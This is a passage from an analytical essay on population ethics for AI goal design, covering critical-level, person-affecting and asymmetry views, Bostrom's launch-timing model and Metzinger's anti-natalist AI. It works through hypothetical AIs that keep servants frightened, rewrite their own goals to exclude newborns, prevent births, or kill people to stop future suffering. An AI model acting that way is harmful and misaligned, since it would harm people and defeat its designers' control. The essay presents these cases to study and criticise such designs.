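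The reply that Thornley finds more promising treats lives like fires. If a fire goes out and someone lights an identical one in the same place, the second is a new fire. Likewise, the duplicate is a new person, however closely he resembles the old one. But then a wonderful life that keeps blinking out of existence for an instant becomes a long series of short lives, and the critical level is subtracted for each one. Enough of these blinking lives would be worse than any population of awful ones.

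Operating systems routinely pause one program to run another, and an AI might likewise store a mind for a thousand years until energy was more plentiful. If a pause ends a life, then pausing the model's best mind once, halfway through, turns a life worth 24 into two worth 12, which together contribute 4 instead of 14. Two evenly spaced pauses turn it into three lives worth 8, which together contribute −6, so the AI would rather not have created the mind. If a pause doesn't end a life, restarting a stored mind doesn't require subtracting the critical level again, so the AI would tend to wake its old minds repeatedly instead of creating new ones.

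Copying is an even harder case. Thornley imagines doctors dividing a woman's brain between two bodies, each of which continues her stream of consciousness. If the critical level is subtracted again for each division, a person who keeps dividing into branches with good but short experiences can make the world worse than any number of awful lives would. If it isn't, a huge number of branches barely worth living can be better than any population of wonderful lives, which is another form of the repugnant conclusion.

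In the model, if a copied mind doesn't count as a new life, the AI makes one mind, copies it 4,999 times at once and runs them all at level 10. It subtracts the critical level of 10 only once and ends up with the same population as under the total view. If each copy does count as a new life, it makes 1,464 minds at level 24. If no mind can exceed level 8, the AI makes 6,097 copies under the first rule and nobody under the second. The designers' rule about whether a copied file starts a life therefore matters as much as the critical level itself.

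Thornley takes this as a reason to move towards the total view. Someone who is already sure that the boundary between lives matters could accept that a few cells sometimes make a large difference. That answer helps designers less, because they have to write a rule for minds that nobody has built. An AI that maximises V will favour whatever kind of mind the rule subtracts too little for. It could even edit an existing mind into a completely different one, in steps too small to end the life, and so create a new person without subtracting the critical level again.

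### The sadistic conclusion

In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) uses the term *sadistic conclusion* for the claim that, when nobody else is affected, it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones. Critical-level views with a positive level imply this. With a level of 10, one life at −5 contributes −15 and 100 lives at 9 contribute −100, so adding the one bad life is better. In a stronger version, however many people have awful lives, some population in which everyone has a good life would be worse.

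An AI that was free to create nobody would choose neither group. But it might share the world with people who decide for themselves whether to have children. If they were going to have 100 children, each with a life at 9, the AI would count those births as a loss of 100. It would create a mind at −80, a loss of 90, if that were the only way to prevent the births.

Blackorby and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that on critical-level views, adding someone with a bad life always makes the world worse, even when it is the smaller of two losses. On the average view, adding that person can make the world better if the existing people are even more miserable. They are right about this difference, but it doesn't make the comparison easier to accept.

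Defenders can also point out that rival views have the same problem. *Revisiting variable value population principles* describes a well-known tension between avoiding the repugnant conclusion and avoiding the sadistic one. Arrhenius gives an example from a theory by Ng, on which each additional person counts for less than the one before. Starting with one person at welfare 100, adding one person at −1 gives a value of about 94, while adding two people at 1 gives about 92. Arrhenius also proves that any ranking based on welfare that meets three reasonable conditions leads to at least one of three conclusions that most people reject.

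Another reply is that lives below the critical level aren't really good, so the true zero is at 10. This removes the sadistic conclusion by definition. But Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, shows that there must still be two lives, one just above the level and one just below, that differ only by a gumdrop's worth of pleasure and a hangnail's worth of pain. Enough lives of the first kind would be better than any population of wonderful lives, and enough of the second would be worse than any population of awful ones. An AI might fill galaxies with the first kind and go to great lengths to prevent the second, although hardly anyone could tell them apart.

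### A range in place of a level

Broome starts from the thought that "adding a person to the world is very often ethically neutral", and that this is true at many welfare levels. A critical-range view captures part of this thought. The AI compares populations of different sizes at every critical level in the range, and one population is better overall only if it is better at all of them. If the range runs from 0 to 10, adding a life at 6 makes the world better at critical levels below 6 and worse at levels above 6, so the worlds with and without that life are incomparable.

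Bossert and colleagues use the term *critical set* for the levels at which adding someone leads to this kind of incomparability. They show that the set can't have gaps. Suppose it included 3 and 7 but not 5. Adding a person at 5 would then be either at least as good as adding nobody or at most as good. If it were at least as good, adding a person at 7 would be too, so 7 wouldn't belong to the set. If it were at most as good, adding a person at 3 would be too, so 3 wouldn't belong.

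They also correct a common mistake about the ends of the range. Some philosophers require the better population to score higher at every critical level, while others also let it tie at some of them, and many writers have treated the two rules as the same. Suppose that the best possible life is at level 10. A population at that level ties with the empty world at the critical level of 10 and scores higher at every lower one. If an AI's code compares the populations with "≥", which allows ties, making 5,000 such minds is an improvement, but if it uses ">", making them is incomparable with making none.

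Without a limit on welfare, a range from 0 to 10 rules out many populations. Those with minds below level 10 are worse than the one with 5,000 minds at 10, and those with minds above 24.1 are worse than the one with 1,464 minds at 24.1. None of the populations between these two levels is better than another. With a limit of 8, the range rules out much less. The AI can create any number of minds from zero to 6,097, all at level 8, and none of these populations is better than another. The view was meant to avoid an arbitrary threshold, but under this limit it doesn't settle whether the AI should create anyone.

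Because no option is best, the AI needs a default rule. If it accepts any option that no other option beats, it has thousands to choose from, and its choice may depend on the order in which they are listed. If it changes the status quo only for something better, it creates nobody when the limit is 8. If it breaks ties with the middle of the range, it uses a critical level of 5 and creates 6,097 minds. A tie-breaking level of 9 would again lead it to create none, so the designers still have to choose a single number.

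The range from 0 to 10 is equivalent to a critical level of 5 with a required lead. One population is better than another only if its total, measured against that level, is higher by at least 5 times the difference in their sizes (or by more than that, if ties don't count). *Population ethics with thresholds* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga) studies a wider class of such rules, including some with a constant threshold. If the required lead were constant, an AI with cosmic resources would act much like one with a single critical level, because the totals grow with its budget and the required lead doesn't.

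A range of critical levels weakens the sadistic conclusion but doesn't remove it. One life at −5 is worse than 100 lives at 9 if the critical level is 0, but better if it is 10, so a range that includes both levels makes the two options incomparable. An AI forced to choose could pick the miserable life without breaking its rule. Incomparability can also cancel out harms to other people, which Broome calls greedy neutrality. Thornley proposes putting the imprecision in the exchange rates between good and bad experiences within a life instead. He argues that this avoids every form of the sadistic conclusion, but it leaves some populations incomparable, so a maximiser would still need a tie-breaking rule.

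Incomparable options can lead the AI to an outcome that is worse by its own standard. Suppose it plans to create a mind at level 8. It may cancel the plan, since the result is not worse. Later it may adopt a plan to create a mind at level 7, for the same reason. The AI has then replaced a better life with a worse one, though each step was permissible. To prevent this, it would have to remember the options it had given up and refuse anything worse than one of them.

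## Views on which only existing people count

A critical range makes the AI neutral about adding some lives. Person-affecting views, summed up by Narveson's slogan about "making happy people", extend that neutrality to happy lives in general. In another remark from his 1973 paper, quoted by Greaves, Narveson says that morality concerns "how we treat whatever people there are", and that a preference for more or fewer of them is "a matter of taste".

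An AI that followed Narveson would use the resources of the cosmos to benefit people who already exist, and would not create new people for their own sake. Suppose that ten people are alive when it takes control, and that they turn resources into welfare in the same way as the minds in the model. Because returns diminish, the AI gives each person a tenth of the resources, and each reaches a welfare level of 316. Their total welfare is about 3,160, or 6% of what the total view would produce.

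A larger budget makes the ten existing people better off without adding to their number. If 10¹⁰ people shared the 10¹³ stars of the Virgo Supercluster, each would have a thousand stars and might have no use for many of them. If no life can go above level 8, the ten people need only 1,640 units in total, and the AI has no use for the other 998,360, except perhaps to protect those people from accidents and rivals.

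### Company, children and servants

The AI still has reason to create people as a means of benefiting the ten who already exist. At level 316, raising the welfare of one of the ten by another unit takes about 632 units of resources, while creating a mind at the neutral level takes only 100. The AI would therefore do better to create a companion or servant if that newcomer added more than about 0.16 units to the welfare of one of the ten. It would give no weight to the newcomer's own welfare. If a servant worked slightly better when frightened, the AI would keep it frightened, unless the designers had added the procreation asymmetry, which counts miserable lives against an outcome.

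Children are different because their parents care how they fare. Suppose each unit of a child's welfare adds a tenth of a unit to its parent's. If each of the ten can have one child, the AI gives each child a welfare level of 31, and each parent ends up at about 317. If there is no limit on the number of children, it gives each parent about 450, all at level 10, which is the level the total view would choose. The parents keep only a tenth of the resources, but their children's welfare raises their own to about 550.

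An AI that gives moral weight to only ten existing people might fill the future with others if the ten cared enough about those who came after them, even though few people could care as much about their 450th child as about their first.

### Who is on the list

Greaves describes three ways to say exactly whose welfare counts. In the model with ten existing people, they give these results:

| Version | Whose welfare counts | What the AI builds |
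|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Those alive now | Ten people at level 316 |
| Necessitarianism | Those who will exist whatever the AI does | The same, if the AI can prevent every birth |
| Actualism | Those who actually exist at some time | Any number from ten to 5,000, depending on its plan |

Presentism has few serious defenders, if any. Greaves tests it with two future populations of equal size, one blissful and one in hell, neither of which contains anyone alive today. Presentism implies that the two futures are equally good. An AI that held it would make no effort to clean up a poison that would harm only people born two centuries later.

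Necessitarianism, which the philosopher David Heyd advocates, counts only people who will exist regardless of what the agent does. It does better for an agent with little power, since that may still include many future people. An AI would have to consider fewer people as it became more powerful, and if it could prevent any birth, it would have to consider only people already alive.

This can lead to strange reversals, in which adding an option the AI doesn't take changes its choice between the others. Suppose the AI can put Ann at welfare level 11 and Bea at 1, or Ann at 10 and Bea at 100. Both women exist either way, so the AI counts both and chooses the second option. Now add a third option, in which Ann is at 10 and Bea never exists. Bea's existence now depends on the choice, so the AI ignores her welfare and picks the first option, giving up 99 units of it for one of Ann's. Greaves uses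 a case with this structure to argue against necessitarianism.

Actualism is perhaps the most popular of the three, and the hardest to program, because the AI's plan determines whom it should count. If it plans to keep the budget for the ten, only they will ever exist, and no other plan would be better for them. If it plans to add 4,990 minds and put everyone at level 10, 5,000 people will exist, and no other plan would be better for that group. The same is true of every population size in between, so the AI could settle on whichever plan it considered first. Designers might tell it to pick the plan with the highest total, counting everyone who would exist under that plan, but this rule is the same as the total view.

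### Fixing the list or updating it

An AI that counts only people alive now will still be running after others are born. If its designers fix the list of those people at launch, a twin born just before launch counts fully but one born just after doesn't count at all, however long they both live. A child born later who lives at welfare level 20 uses 500 units of resources, which would raise the welfare of someone on the list by 0.8. The AI would take those resources from the child and give them to the person on the list, unless the loss upset the child's parents enough to lower their welfare by more than 0.8.

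The AI would keep the people on its list alive for as long as it could. If they all died, it would have no reason to keep anyone else alive. Mogensen mentions philosophers who regard humanity itself as an existing thing of value that we should conserve. Designers who agreed would have to give the AI that aim separately.

The AI could update the list at every birth, but its goal would then keep changing. Suppose each of the ten will have one child. Once the children are born, the AI will divide the budget among twenty people, who will each reach level 223. At launch, however, the list contains only the original ten, and each of them would lose 93 units by sharing the budget. The AI therefore has a reason to prevent the births, unless having a child is worth at least 93 units to each parent. It could also avoid the loss by spending the budget on the parents before the children are born, or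 by rewriting its goal so that the children never join the list.

That reasoning assumes that the AI judges the future only by the welfare of people alive today. Suppose instead that its designers reward it each year for the total welfare of everyone then alive. Twenty people at level 223 have a total of about 4,470, compared with 3,160 for ten at 316, so the AI would gain by hastening births. It would continue until there were 5,000 people at level 10. A reward for average welfare would give it a reason to prevent births instead. Designers could describe any of these systems as caring about whoever is alive, and might not notice the difference until the first children were born.

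### Choosing between possible people

The AI will sometimes still create people, because those alive want settlers, colleagues or children. It may then have to choose between two groups that could never both exist. Suppose that two designs for 1,000 settlers need the same resources and get the same work done, but the settlers would live at level 50 under one design and at level 5 under the other. Each design would create different people, so those at level 5 couldn't complain that the AI had made them worse off, since they would otherwise never have existed. A presentist or necessitarian AI would be indifferent between the designs, and would choose the worse one if it saved a single unit of resources.

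This is the *non-identity problem*. Parfit's best-known example is a girl who has a child at 14 and gives it a hard life, though one worth living. If she had waited until she was 21, she would have had a different child with a much better life. Most people think she should have waited, and their first explanation is that having a child so young was worse for her child.

In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham tries to make that explanation usable. He defines the harm to a person who exists in an outcome as the gap between their welfare in that outcome and the highest welfare they have in any available outcome, counting non-existence as zero. The agent may choose any option with the least total harm. If the options are to give two people 10 each or to give one 15 and the other 0, the first does 5 units of harm and the second does 10, so the agent must choose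 the first.

He then changes what it means for a person to appear in two outcomes. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if someone relevantly like Bob is a plumber in another possible world. For moral purposes, Meacham matches people across outcomes by four rules:

- Each person has at most one match in another outcome, and no two people share one.
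- People who already exist when the agent chooses keep their own identity.
- As many people as possible have a match.
- If several matchings are left, the agent uses one that gives the least harm.

In Parfit's case, the mother matches herself, so the two possible children match each other. If the first child's life would be at level 5 and the second's at level 10, having a child at age 14 does 5 units of harm and waiting does none. Similarly, the worse design for the settlers does 45,000 units of harm. The matching also avoids the repugnant conclusion. If the choice is between ten people at level 100 and a vast crowd at level 1, ten members of the crowd match the ten happy people, and each falls 99 levels short. Choosing the crowd does 990 units of harm, however large the crowd is, and choosing the happy population does none.

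Meacham discusses choices among a few options, but an AI that designs minds has an enormous number. Suppose it starts with an empty universe and can choose any population in the model. Creating nobody harms no one, and neither does creating one supreme mind at level 999.95, because no option contains a happier mind. Every other population harms someone, because it includes a mind that is worse off than its match, the supreme mind. So the AI may create nobody or one supreme mind, but it may not create 5,000 minds at level 10.

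If ten people already exist, the AI raises them to 316 and is very reluctant to add anyone. The first companion at level 10 would count as a harm of nearly 990, because the AI could have spent the budget on that companion instead. This would protect newcomers from a life of service far better than presentism does, mostly because the AI would avoid creating them.

Greaves reports a related objection from the philosopher Jacob Ross, that the possibility of an even better life seems a poor reason to avoid creating a very good one. Meacham discusses a choice between creating nobody, creating two people with welfare levels of 5 and 10, and creating two people with levels of 6 and 9. In each population, one person is 1 unit worse off than their match in the other, so his view requires creating nobody. He replies that we find this odd only because we assume that adding an option shouldn't change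 how the others compare.

Meacham has a good reason to reject that assumption. Compare ten people at level 10, the same ten at level 10 with another ten at level 5, and all twenty at level 9. Many of us would accept either of the first two populations when only they were available, but would prefer the third to the second and the first to the third. No single ranking fits all these judgments, but Meacham's harm scores do. With all three populations available, the scores are 0, 40 and 10, so the agent should choose the first.

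For an AI with such a view, V must depend on the whole list of options as well as the outcome, and the AI can change that list. Suppose it can create nobody, a mind at level 5, or the same mind at level 10. Creating the mind at level 5 is wrong while level 10 is available. But the AI is allowed to destroy the means of reaching level 10 if it plans to create nobody, since that plan does no harm. It is then allowed to change its plan and create the mind at level 5, because the better option is gone.

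### Greedy neutrality

Another interpretation of Narveson's slogan is that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, but not equally good either. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can cancel harm to other people.

Take four outcomes that are all within the model's budget:

| Outcome | The ten existing people | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 316 each | None |
| B | 316 each | Level 5 |
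| C | 306 each | Level 200 |
| D | 306 each | None |

D is plainly worse than A, because ten people lose 10 units each and nobody gains. C has the same losses but also adds a newcomer. The same eleven people exist in B and C, and the total is 95 higher in C, so C is better than B. If C were worse than A, B would have to be worse than A too. But B only adds a person to A, so by neutrality it isn't worse. So C isn't worse than A, which means that a loss of 100 units no longer makes the world worse when it is combined with an addition that was supposed not to matter.

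With the same numbers, neutrality can also cancel a benefit. Moving from D to A is an improvement. Moving from D to B gives the ten people the same benefit and adds a newcomer at level 5. If B were better than D, then C, which is better than B, would also be better than D. But C only adds a person to D, so neutrality implies that C is not better than D, and therefore that B isn't either. An AI that accepted neutrality could conclude that curing a disease and allowing one extra birth had not improved the world.

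How much harm the AI can cancel depends on the range of welfare levels at which adding someone is neutral. If the range runs from 0 to 10, each newcomer at level 10 can cancel almost 10 units of harm. About a hundred of them could cancel a loss of 990 units, so the AI could take 99 units of welfare from each of the ten people without making the world worse. With resources for 10³⁸ newcomers, it could cancel any harm to 10¹⁰ people. The AI would not be required to harm anyone, but its axiology would give it no reason to choose the harmless option.

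Greaves discusses an even broader version, which Heyd and the philosopher Ralf Bader have defended in different forms. On Heyd's view, two outcomes are incomparable whenever one contains someone whom the other lacks. One person's arrival could turn everyone else's life from bliss to hell, and the result would still not count as worse. Presentism avoids this problem because it counts the harm to the ten people in full, but it ignores whatever the AI does to the newcomer.

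### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view and asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today, setting aside future generations and digital minds. Humans would make this decision before any AI controlled the resources of the cosmos. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

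In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means when x is below about 97%. The limit falls to 33% if superintelligence would add only 20 years, or 67% if it would also make life twice as good.

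Waiting allows time for safety research, but people die in the meantime. Let p be the risk if the launch happened today, r the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the annual death rates before and after launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these delays:

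| Risk today | All years count equally | Future discounted by 3% a year | Discounted, and life after launch twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

The formula also gives the risk that remains at the best time to launch. With no discounting and a risk that falls by 10% a year, people who followed the formula would accept about a 19% chance that everyone dies, provided the risk started above that level. Bostrom notes that when future generations count, very long delays can be best if they reduce the risk of extinction.

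In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. It is then often best to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it. Bostrom adds that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. In a footnote, he discusses the problem of the updated list. If the people in charge always have decades left to live, each new cohort may have its own reasons to delay, and the launch may never happen. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but worries more about it happening under a single dominant actor.

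Commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, several readers objected that Bostrom hadn't defended his ethical premise, although it largely determined his answer. Jan Kulveit pointed out that the calculation leaves out much of what existing people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Another reader argued that considering existing people isn't the same as holding a person-affecting view, because existing people care about the future of humanity. The parents with 450 children illustrate the same point.

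Bostrom answered that he was working out what one view implies and wouldn't endorse it all things considered. He also argued that governments spend far more on the current population than on future generations. His critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent". At 58, Haggstrom is one of the people whose survival Bostrom's model counts, and he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

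Bostrom states the premise openly, but the critics are right about how much depends on it. He estimated in *Superintelligence* that the future could hold 10³⁵ biological human lives. If each counted for only 10⁻²⁰ of a present life, together they would still count for 10¹⁵ present lives. A 1% risk of losing them would then outweigh the extra 1,360 years for everyone alive today.

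## Views that tell the AI to create no one

An AI that counts only existing people ignores whatever happens to the minds it makes for them, including torture. The usual correction is the procreation asymmetry. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, credits Narveson with first discussing it, in 1967, and the philosopher Jeff McMahan with naming it. The simplest way to build it into an AI's goal is

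V = (total welfare of existing people) + (sum of min(w, 0) over new lives)

where min(w, 0) is w for a miserable life and zero for any other.

Suppose the AI can make a mind that will almost certainly live at level 10 but has a one-in-a-million chance of living at −1,000, perhaps because a hardware fault could trap it in terror. On the total view, the expected value of making it is

0.999999 × 10 − 0.000001 × 1,000 ≈ 9.999

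so the AI makes it. On the asymmetry, the happy outcome counts for nothing, which leaves −0.001, and the AI refuses.

An AI with the total view would make such minds as long as the risk of misery was below about 1%. The other AI would refuse at any risk above zero. It would refuse even at a risk of one in a trillion, where the expected loss is a billionth of a unit. These losses add up across many minds. If the AI made the 10³⁸ minds that Bostrom thought our supercluster could support, and each had a one in a million risk of misery, it should expect 10³² of them to be miserable.

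The AI would create nobody for their own sake, but it would still create companions and servants for people already alive, as in the last section. A one-in-a-million risk of misery at −1,000 raises the benefit that each companion or servant must bring to existing people by only 0.001 units.

Mogensen discusses an objection to the asymmetry that the philosopher Nils Holtug based on this reasoning. If the last people on Earth had children instead of letting humanity die out, a few of the billions who might follow would surely be miserable. Their misery counts against having children and the happiness of the rest doesn't count at all, so extinction seems better. Most defenders of the asymmetry don't want this result and have tried to block it in several ways.

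### Reasons that depend on someone existing

Frick compares having children to making promises. We have a reason not to make a promise we will break, but no reason to make one just because we could keep it. We have a reason to keep a promise only once we have made it to somebody.

He argues that reasons to make people happy work the same way. A person's happiness matters because the person matters, and someone who never exists has none of the properties that make people matter. So if the AI doesn't create a happy mind, nobody exists whose missing happiness should concern us. But if it creates a miserable mind, that mind exists and its life falls short of a standard that applies to every life.

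Written as an instruction, this becomes "if you create someone, make sure their life is worth living". The AI can comply by creating a happy mind or by creating nobody, and it violates the instruction only by creating a miserable one.

Frick also explains why some suffering in a good life needn't count against starting that life. Suppose a tennis professional would be embarrassed to lose to an amateur but would gain no glory by winning. The professional will certainly lose a few points, but that is no reason to avoid the match, because only losing the match is embarrassing. Similarly, the good parts of a life can cancel the bad parts without giving anyone a reason to start that life. McMahan called this kind of position "strikingly ad hoc", because in the lives of existing people happiness both cancels suffering and gives us a reason to provide it. Frick replies that this difference between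 existing people and possible people follows from his account of why happiness matters.

This deals with bad moments in a life that is good overall, but the AI's problem is a small chance that a whole life will be bad. People make promises despite a small chance of breaking them, but they usually have another reason to promise. Frick likewise says that people who have other reasons for wanting children may act on them. An AI whose goals contained only the asymmetry would have no other reasons. Frick also argues that the asymmetry is compatible with caring about humanity's long-term survival, but designers would have to give the AI that concern separately.

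Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise Frick's account but find it more plausible than earlier ones. Aaron (2022) attacks the analogies and denies that Frick's conclusion follows from the idea that we help people for their own sake. The second of Aaron's criticisms seems strong, since someone could agree that happiness matters because people matter and still think it good that a happy person came to exist.

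### Letting good lives offset bad ones

Mogensen replies to Holtug that the extinction argument assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall. Anyone who thinks that adding happy people is neutral already has good reason to reject this assumption, as explained in the discussion of greedy neutrality.

He also gives a more direct argument. Take one existing person at level 5 and three options:

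| Option | Existing person | First newcomer | Second newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nobody | 5 | – | – |
| Add two good lives | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Add one bad life and one good life | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The third option seems better than the second, because one newcomer loses 2 units and the other gains 4. Neutrality implies that adding nobody isn't better than the second option, which adds only good lives. If adding nobody were better than the third option, it would also be better than the second. So adding nobody isn't better than the third option either, even though the third includes a miserable life.

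The argument assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's misery. That is easy to accept when the misery is only −1. But someone who thinks no number of slightly happier lives could make up for one life at −1,000 would reject that assumption, and could still refuse to create the mind in the first example.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that creating people is better. The AI would find an empty universe and a mostly happy one incomparable, and would need a default rule to choose between them.

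Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, works out a rule that covers risk. In one of his cases, Adam, who stands for the current generation, has welfare level 10. We can create no one else, or we can create Eve and Cain at level 10 and Abel at −1. Abel would have a complaint if we created him, while nobody would have one if we didn't, so a view based on complaints forbids creating the three. Thomas doesn't find this compelling. He borrows the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. Eve's and Cain's good lives can't require us to create the group, but they may justify it.

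Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, proposes something similar within each life. On this view, the suffering in a life gives us a reason that can require us not to create that life, while the happiness in it gives us a reason that can permit us to create it but not require us to.

When one option contains more people than the other, one of Thomas's rules adds up three things:

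- the difference in welfare for people who exist in both options;
- the difference in welfare between the newcomers in the smaller population and an equal number of newcomers in the larger one;
- the total welfare of the extra people in the larger population, but only if it is negative.

If the alternative is to create nobody, all the newcomers are extra. Eve, Cain and Abel have a total of 19, so this part of the sum is zero and we may create them. If Abel were at −30, the total would be −10 and we would have to refuse. The rule also gives the expected answer to the non-identity problem. If the AI is going to create 1,000 settlers anyway, it must choose the design that puts them at level 50, not the one that puts them at level 5.

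Thomas extends the rule to gambles with three principles, which also apply to the mind with a one-in-a-million chance of misery. First, the verdict shouldn't change if that mind is replaced with a million minds that all share its luck. Second, it shouldn't change if their luck is rearranged so that exactly one of them is miserable in every outcome, because each still faces the same odds. Third, it shouldn't matter which one is miserable. The gamble therefore gets the same verdict as creating one miserable mind and 999,999 happy ones for certain. Their total welfare is nearly 10 million, so the AI may create them, and it may therefore create the original mind.

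| Rule | Score for making the risky mind | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 9.999 | Must make it |
| Asymmetry without offsetting | −0.001 | Must not make it |
| Thomas's rule | 0 | May do either |

The scores in the table assume that making the mind leaves existing people no worse off. Thomas calls his rule "hard" because it forbids adding people if doing so leaves those who exist anyway even slightly worse off. A mind at level 10 takes 200 units of resources, which could have raised the welfare of one of the ten existing people by about 0.3, so the hard rule forbids the AI to make it. On a "soft" version, the new mind's good life could justify that loss. If nobody could live above level 8, the ten people would have no use for most of the AI's resources, and both versions would allow the AI to fill the rest of space or leave it empty.

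All this concerns choices between two options. Thomas warns that with three or more, the asymmetry can lead to cycles, in which we ought to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. He suggests borrowing a solution from voting theory, where majority preferences can form the same kind of cycle. An AI that can design any population would constantly face such choices, so what it built might depend on which voting method it used.

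### Benatar's argument that existence is always a harm

The philosopher David Benatar sees an asymmetry between the pleasures and pains within a single life. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but that the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who misses it. Never existing therefore has an advantage and no disadvantage compared with any life that contains some pain. Since every human life contains some pain, he concludes that coming into existence is always a net harm. In his words, "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people".

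Mogensen argues that Benatar's own judgments undermine this conclusion. Benatar says that a mildly pleasant life without pain, such as one with two periods at level 1, is no worse for someone than never existing. A life with one period at 5 and one at −1 seems better than that life, because it gains 4 units in one period and loses 2 in the other. If it is better, it too is no worse than never existing, despite the pain. To avoid this result, Benatar would seemingly have to deny that accepting some pain in return for greater happiness ever makes anyone better off.

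An AI that accepted Benatar's view would be indifferent to making a mind that could never feel pain. Evolution made pain part of human life, but a designer might be able to leave it out. The AI would probably still create nobody, because it could never be certain that the design had worked. Even a tiny chance of one headache would be enough to make it refuse, whereas an AI that applied the asymmetry to whole lives would refuse only if there were at least a tiny chance of a miserable life.

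Frick discusses another argument against having children, this one about consent, from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. In her example, a rich man drops gold bars worth $5 million each on a neighbouring island. One bar breaks someone's arm, and the victim admits that he is better off overall. Shiffrin still finds the act disturbing, because the man harmed someone without consent merely to provide a benefit. Breaking an unconscious driver's arm while pulling her from a car about to explode would be different, because it would save her from something worse. Creating a child is like dropping the gold, because a child who never exists isn't in danger.

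An AI couldn't meet the objection by designing minds that would be glad it had made them. The man with the broken arm is also glad to have the money, but his later approval isn't the consent Shiffrin has in mind.

### Refusing, preventing and ending lives

Critics often treat "better if nobody existed" as a recommendation to kill everyone. The conclusion could lead an AI to three very different policies, each of which needs its own premises:

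| Policy | What the AI has to accept |
|---|---|
| Create nobody itself | Misery counts against making a new life, and happiness neither counts in favour nor offsets misery |
| Stop others from creating anyone | The same, and it should reduce misery whoever causes it, even against parents' wishes |
| End existing lives | Future happiness in a life doesn't make up for future suffering, or killing is the only way to prevent births; and nothing forbids killing |

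Whether the AI moves from the first policy to the second depends on how its designers formulate the asymmetry. Frick distinguishes a version about reasons, on which we have a reason not to create a miserable person, from a version about outcomes, on which a miserable life makes the world worse. Designers could implement the version about reasons by removing "create a mind" from the AI's list of actions, and the AI would then leave human parents alone. If they put the version about outcomes into V, a child born to human parents lowers V as much as a mind the AI makes itself, provided both run the same risk of misery.

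The asymmetry gives the AI no direct reason to kill happy people, since existing people count in full. Take the 100 people from the earlier example, each with 20 units of welfare still to come. Killing them would lose 2,000 units. If each of their descendants had a one-in-a-million chance of a life at −1,000, preventing a birth would be worth 0.001 units. So if killing were the only way to prevent births, the AI would kill them once it expected more than 2 million descendants. Putting a contraceptive in the water would usually do less harm. If going without children lowered each person's welfare by 5 units, the total loss would be 500 units, and the AI would use the contraceptive if it expected to prevent more than 500,000 births.

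*Negative utilitarianism*, the view that we should only minimise suffering, leads to the third policy much more directly. If each person's remaining 20 units are 25 units of happiness minus 5 of suffering, the AI considers only the suffering, so it counts each painless death as an improvement of 5.

### Metzinger's benevolent AI

Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that respects human values and understands ethics better than we do. It finds that animals and people suffer far more than they realise, and that the good in their lives almost never even equals the bad. They don't notice this because of what Metzinger calls *existence bias*, an evolved tendency to do almost anything to stay alive. Since the AI also knows that nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is best for all future self-conscious beings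 on this planet.

Metzinger offers this as a thought experiment, not a prediction. He says anti-natalists generally don't demand killing and would rather humanity ended peacefully, by not having children. His AI gently presents its findings and tries to persuade people, and he expects humans would immediately declare war on it. He doesn't say what the AI would do if people ignored it, which is when the difference between refusing to create people and preventing others from creating them would matter most.

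Much of the argument rests on the factual claim that biological lives are mostly bad. If that were true, an AI with the total view would also want to stop biological births, but it would then fill space with happy digital minds. Metzinger's AI doesn't do this because it has decided to minimise suffering instead of maximising happiness. He allows that the claim may be false, or that the AI could make our lives good by redesigning our brains, but wild animals would still suffer.

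In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor objects that the outcome depends on how the AI's creators defined ethics for it. If it learned human values from the choices people make, it could never discover an existence bias, because it would treat the choice to go on living as evidence of what people value. If it worked out what better-informed and more consistent people would want, its creators would have to choose one of many ways of doing so. Gloor also thinks the scenario gives too little weight to people's life goals, which aren't just a matter of how they feel. He would prefer an AI that sought a compromise with broad support, and expects such a compromise to rule out universal anti-natalism.

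Gloor's objection weakens the suggestion that a wiser mind would discover that we shouldn't exist. The scenario is no less likely, though, because an AI's creators could build that conclusion in by accident. Gloor asks whether we would veto such a conclusion in advance or allow that the AI might know our values better than we do. Designers who give the AI a fixed axiology have to answer before hearing its arguments.

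### Is negative utilitarianism worse than the total view?

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected to negative utilitarianism by imagining a weapon that could kill every human instantly and painlessly. Everyone would suffer at least a little if they lived, so it seems a negative utilitarian should use the weapon. Mogensen points out that the weapon would have to kill every creature that can suffer, since the animals left behind might suffer more without us.

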